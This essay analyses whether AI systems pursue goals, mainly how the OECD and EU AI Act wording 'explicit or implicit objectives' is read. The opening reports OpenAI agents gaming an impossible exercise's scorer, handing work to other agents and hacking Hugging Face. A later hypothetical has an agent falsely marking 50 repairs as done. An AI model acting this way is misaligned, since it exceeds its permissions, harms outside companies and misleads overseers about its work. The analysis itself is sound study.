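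The incident doesn't clearly show a standing goal in any single agent. Each one started with an exercise and a limited budget, and most of what it did makes sense as an attempt to pass that exercise by forbidden means. There is stronger evidence of a standing goal in the group. One agent passed its notes to another that had the same exercise and a much larger budget, and the second agent continued the work and organised many others. The project therefore outlasted the agent that started it, although nobody had asked for it.

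A test like the one with the blocks could easily miss this. On an impossible exercise, an agent that fully uses its abilities does no better than one that acts at random, so the formula gives 0/0. An evaluator using only that formula would have learned nothing from the agents that went on to attack a company. A test for pursuit should therefore record what an agent does when it can't reach the goal in the intended way, as well as how close it gets to the goal.

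The account may be unreliable because the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, to read the transcripts, and didn't check the labels in the table in detail. They worry that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents in them. The transcripts came mostly from agents that had found the message exchange, out of tens of thousands that OpenAI launched, so they don't show how a typical agent behaved. The investigation didn't cover whether the behaviour belonged to a wider pattern or how it arose in training. An agent might have wanted to pass only because this exercise set that target, or it might equally have learned in training to seek a high score wherever there is one.

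Experiments could distinguish between these explanations. Researchers could give the same model exercises that it can solve and see whether it still tries to fool the scorer. They could tell it that nobody will score the result, which should remove any reason to study the scorer. They could also let it read the other agents' messages without giving it an exercise and see whether it joins in. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model, which OpenAI says it has since deactivated and closed to its own researchers. Researchers could start with GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran the other 5% and is available to the public.

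## How to apply "explicit or implicit objectives" in the OECD and EU definitions

A company that sells software in the European Union needs to know whether the software is an "AI system" under the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The Act defines an AI system partly as one that works "for explicit or implicit objectives". The organisations that drafted and explained this phrase seem to have meant something much weaker than having goals and acting on them, although the phrase on its own can suggest that every AI system does both.

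### Why the OECD dropped "human-defined"

The phrase "explicit or implicit objectives" comes from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that develops common policy standards. Its 2019 principles on AI defined an AI system as a machine-based system that "can, for a given set of human-defined objectives", make predictions, recommendations or decisions. That definition fits the ability reading well, since people supply the objectives and the system is able to serve them.

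The OECD's Council adopted a new definition of an AI system on 8 November 2023, according to the background note to the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence*. Under the new definition, an AI system "infers", for explicit or implicit objectives, how to generate outputs from its input. The OECD removed the words "can" and "human-defined" from the earlier definition. It explained why it removed "human-defined" but not why it removed "can", so the missing "can" is weak evidence that the OECD thinks AI systems pursue objectives.

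According to the OECD, an objective is explicit when a developer programs it directly into the system, and implicit when it underlies rules that people wrote or when the system learns it. For example, engineers may program a self-driving system to obey traffic rules, but the system doesn't "know" its implicit objective of protecting lives. ChatGPT also acquired its objectives without explicit programming, partly by imitating human-written text and partly from human ratings of its answers.

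The driving example is good evidence that a system needn't pursue its implicit objectives. Suppose a car's only rule is to stop at red lights. If a child runs into the road while the light is green, the car keeps going. People wrote the rule to protect lives, but that purpose plays no part in how the car chooses its actions.

The OECD's 2024 explanatory memorandum sorts objectives into four overlapping groups: those a developer encodes directly, those implicit in rules, those implicit in training data, and those that nobody fully knows in advance. A recommender system that gradually learns what a user likes belongs in the last group. The OECD maintains that people can always trace an AI system's objectives back to a human. In chess, for example, humans gave Deep Blue and AlphaZero (a DeepMind program that learned by playing against itself) the rules, and the machines found good moves by reasoning.

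An objective can trace back to a human who never wanted it. If a chatbot learns to flatter users because flattering answers got high ratings, the habit traces back to whoever decided to train on ratings, though that person may hate flattery. The OECD's explanatory memorandum says that some systems develop sub-objectives and set objectives for other systems.

Aspen Digital's *Lineage Entries*, a commentary on definitions of AI, offers another explanation for the new wording. It conjectures that "explicit or implicit" was meant to cover principles such as "be honest", which are more abstract than objectives. Its example is Constitutional AI, a method in which AI models supervise the training of other models using principles that people wrote.

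Other lawmakers have copied the phrase into the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI and the AI law that Colorado passed the same year. California's definition keeps the word "can", describing a system that can, for explicit or implicit objectives, infer how to generate outputs. A US federal statute from 2020 uses the OECD's older wording, including "human-defined". It would be strange to conclude from the word "can" that the same chatbot pursues goals under Colorado's law but merely has abilities under California's.

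### What the EU definition requires

Under *Article 3* of the AI Act, an AI system:

1. runs on machines
2. is designed to work with some degree of autonomy
3. may adapt after deployment, but doesn't have to
4. works for explicit or implicit objectives
5. infers from its input how to generate outputs
6. generates outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions
7. can affect a physical or virtual environment through those outputs.

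The *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) discuss these elements in turn. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, published the guidelines on 6 February 2025 and formally adopted them on 29 July. They aren't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

According to the guidelines, explicit objectives are "clearly stated goals" that the developer encodes directly into the system. A developer might specify them as a cost function to minimise (a measure of how badly the system is doing), a probability, or a total reward. Implicit objectives are unstated goals that can be deduced from the system's behaviour or the assumptions behind it. They may come from the training data or the system's interaction with its environment.

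An "objective" could therefore be a goal the system pursues, a target its designers optimised it for, or a description that fits its behaviour. The guidelines mostly describe explicit objectives as designers' targets and implicit ones as something an observer can work out. A goal the system actually pursues would also qualify, but the guidelines don't require one for either kind of objective.

Two other passages that could be cited for the pursuit reading don't require it. The Commission calls objectives "internal to the system" to distinguish the system's tasks from the use its provider has in mind. It also writes that AI systems "are not passive, but actively impact the environments in which they are deployed", but this explains the seventh element, which concerns the effects of outputs. A system can have such effects without wanting anything, as a spam filter does when it affects an inbox.

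The guidelines also make the pursuit reading hard to defend. They divide a system's life into a building phase and a use phase, and not every element of the definition has to be present in both. A system could therefore meet the definition because developers used an objective to train it, even if nothing in the finished program refers to that objective.

The element about objectives also excludes very little. Shah's point that any behaviour maximises some utility function applies here, because anyone can deduce an objective from any behaviour. A spreadsheet that adds up a column has the objective of adding correctly. The Commission excludes ordinary spreadsheets from the definition because they don't infer anything. It gives similar reasons for every other type of software it excludes, and never argues that a system falls outside the definition because it lacks an objective.

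### Objectives and intended purpose

The Act's introductory recitals say that a system's objective can differ from its **intended purpose**, which is the use the provider intends, as described in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. In the Commission's example, the objective of a company's virtual assistant might be to answer questions about a set of documents accurately and with few failures, while its intended purpose might be to help one department do its work.

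The assistant could meet its objective without serving its purpose. For example, it could answer 98% of questions correctly according to documents that are two years out of date. A provider can also change the purpose without changing the system. If it starts selling a novel-summarising tool to judges for preparing rulings, the training objective stays the same, but the new use could bring the tool under the Act's stricter rules for high-risk systems.

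Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines an AI system's performance as its "ability" to "achieve its intended purpose". This is the ability reading, with the goal set by the provider. A system performs well under this definition if it can do what it is sold to do, whether or not it cares about the result.

### General-purpose models

The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that is general enough to be "capable of competently performing" many different tasks, and that developers can build into many other systems. The definition doesn't mention objectives. The law firm Freshfields points out that the Act doesn't define an AI model in general.

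The definition is clearly about what a model is able to do. A language model that can translate, write code and summarise contracts qualifies even when nobody is using it. It might still qualify if its developer trained it to refuse half of those tasks, since refusing a task doesn't show that a model can't do it. The definition is closer to Goertzel's idea of achieving varied goals in varied environments than to Legg and Hutter's formula, which gives a low score to a system that waits for instructions.

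The definition is about breadth, so being extremely good at one thing isn't enough. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) explains that a general-purpose model needn't be among the most capable, and that one of the most capable models could be too narrow to qualify. For example, a program that beats every human at Go but can't do anything else wouldn't qualify.

*Recital 97* says that the Act should distinguish models from systems and define general-purpose models by their "key functional characteristics". When a developer adds a component such as a chat window to a model, the product may be a general-purpose AI *system*, which the Act defines by its "capability to serve a variety of purposes". That phrase describes an ability too, but the product must also meet the definition of an AI system, which refers to objectives.

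### Four systems

The Commission uses a spam filter as an example of an AI system that learns from labelled data. People mark emails as spam or not spam, and the filter learns patterns that separate them. The objective lies in the cost function that the developers chose for training. Suppose two filters sort the same 1,000 emails. The first lets through 20 spam messages and blocks no genuine emails, while the second lets through 4 spam messages but blocks 10 genuine emails. If every error adds 1 point to the cost, the totals are 20 and 14, so training favours the second filter. If blocking a genuine email adds 5 points instead, the second filter's total rises to 54 and training favours the first.

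Once the filter is in use, it scores each message without calculating the cost. If spammers change their wording and half their messages get through, it doesn't look for another way to stop them unless someone has added a way for it to learn. It has an explicit objective and falls under the definition, but shows none of the three marks of pursuit.

Older chess programs use minimax, a method that picks the best move on the assumption that the opponent will always find the best reply. The objective is explicit because it is written into the code that scores positions. The program also selects moves for their effect on the game, which is the first mark of pursuit. Yet the European Commission lists a minimax chess program among the systems outside the EU definition, because it can assess positions without learning from data.

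AlphaZero would probably meet the definition, because the guidelines count reinforcement learning as an AI technique. Both programs select moves to win the game, but the definition would treat them differently because developers built them in different ways.

The Commission's line is doubtful, because elsewhere in the guidelines it counts "search and optimisation methods" as AI techniques, and minimax is a search method. The OECD uses Deep Blue, which also searched through moves, to explain how a machine reasons its way to outputs that humans didn't specify. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties' *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025), published a day after the guidelines, criticises them as unclear, and on this example the criticism seems fair.

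A chatbot can have both explicit and implicit objectives. Developers first train its language model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word), which gives it an explicit objective. They may then give it a second explicit objective by training it to produce answers that people rate highly. It may also pick up implicit objectives from its training text and the ratings, such as sounding confident.

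When a user types "write a letter to my landlord about the damp", the request gives the chatbot a goal for that task. Under the Act, the request looks more like input data, defined as data that a system uses to produce an output, although the guidelines' description of objectives as "the goals of the tasks to be performed" might include it. The chatbot has enough other objectives to satisfy that part of the definition either way. But the request matters a good deal when assessing whether the chatbot pursues a goal, because writing the letter may be the only goal that explains what it does next. Its training target is little help in predicting whether it would do anything after finishing the letter.

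Suppose a housing association asks an AI agent to clear 200 overdue repairs by Friday. The agent can email builders and update the association's database. It books 150 repairs, can't find a builder for the other 50, and marks those as done.

One objective comes from the instruction, to get the number of overdue repairs down to zero. Others come from the training of the agent's language model. The intended purpose is to help staff get homes repaired. An observer might also infer an implicit objective from the 50 false entries, such as making the list look empty. All of these can be objectives under the guidelines, so the guidelines don't determine which one the agent was pursuing.

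A tester could find out more by repeating the task with a builder who has time for all 50 jobs. If the agent still marks the jobs as done without booking the builder, an objective of emptying the list explains its behaviour better than an objective of repairing the homes. If it books the builder, the tester should try other obstacles, since booking repairs also empties the list.

The OpenAI agents that hacked into Hugging Face raise the same difficulty. Key4biz's *il vuoto probatorio degli agenti dopo il Digital Omnibus*, an Italian commentary on the Act, observes that the intrusion was not the objective of their task. But someone could infer from the agents' behaviour an implicit objective of learning how the scoring program worked. Calling this an objective in the legal sense doesn't show whether it would have lasted beyond the exercise.

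### Guidance on agents and the 2026 amendments

The Act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission's FAQ entry *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* describes an agent as something that processes input from its environment and takes actions that may affect that environment. Agents will typically contain a general-purpose model and count as AI systems, so the Commission considers the existing definitions sufficient. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI agents covered by EU rules ‘mainly’ as general-purpose AI systems* that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, took a similar view in April 2026.

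The Commission calls its position on agents preliminary. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union* lists the Commission's AI Act guidelines up to July 2026, and none of them is on agents.

An agent's freedom to act can still affect how strictly it is regulated. According to the Commission, a general-purpose model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive in designating it as posing systemic risk, which brings extra duties. These factors concern what a model can do and what it has access to, which correspond to intelligence and affordances, two of Bengio's three ingredients of dangerous agency. They don't cover the third, goal-directedness.

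Goal-directedness does appear in the voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models that the Commission published in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter lists a model's capabilities separately from its propensities (what it tends to do), which include "goal-pursuing" and "power-seeking". A regulator who wants evidence that a model pursues goals would do better to start with this list than with the definition of an AI system.

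Some legal experts doubt that the existing rules go far enough. In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, the journalist Joana Soares (2026) connects these doubts to recent incidents, including one in which a Google Gemini model got into three real companies' systems during a security test. The definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research or development before they go on the market. Read literally, it would exclude the internal OpenAI model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, however capable that model was. Key4biz adds that the rules most directly about a system's actions, such as those on logging and human oversight, apply only to high-risk systems, and an agent might not be one.

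The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, postponed those high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028. It left the definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose model unchanged. In Article 3 it only narrowed the definition of "safety component" and added definitions of smaller companies.

It also banned, from 2 December 2026, AI systems that generate sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) explains that for providers, "Capability alone does not engage the prohibition". A provider breaks the rule if the system is intended to generate such material, or if such material is a foreseeable and reproducible outcome and the system lacks adequate safeguards. An organisation that uses the system breaks the rule only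 if it uses the system to generate such material. The purposes that count are the provider's and the user's, not any the system itself might be pursuing, which seems sensible, since the victim is harmed either way.

### What the definition shows about pursuit

Suppose someone argues that a company's spam filter will resist being switched off:

- The filter is an AI system under the Act. (true)
- Every AI system under the Act has objectives. (true, if "objective" includes a training target)
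- A system with objectives has a reason to stay on. (pursues, if it has a goal that reaches into the future)
- Therefore the filter has a reason to stay on.

The word "objectives" changes meaning between the second line and the third. The Act can establish that developers optimised the filter for something, but the third line is true only if a lasting goal guides what the filter does.

We can reasonably infer from a system's legal status as an AI system that it produces outputs without a human specifying each one, and that its designers set it an objective or its behaviour fits one. That status alone isn't good reason to infer that the system chooses actions to achieve the objective, works around obstacles, or carries on after its task ends. A system could do all of these things, but showing that it does requires evidence from its behaviour or design.

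A system that falls outside the definition may still pursue a goal. The minimax program, for example, chooses moves for their consequences. A script with fixed rules could also try to buy concert tickets, switch to another website when one sells out, and start again every morning. The script might not count as an AI system because a person wrote all its rules, but it would show more persistence than the spam filter.

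The technical documents that the Act requires for high-risk systems can still help a tester, because they must describe what the system is designed to optimise for. If the documents for a recruitment system list the share of its recommended candidates whom employers hire, a tester can look for cases where increasing that share doesn't improve recruitment. The system might, for example, recommend only candidates who resemble the people an employer hired before. That would be evidence that its training target shaped its choices. To find out whether it was pursuing the target, the tester would need to change what employers want and see whether the recommendations change to match.
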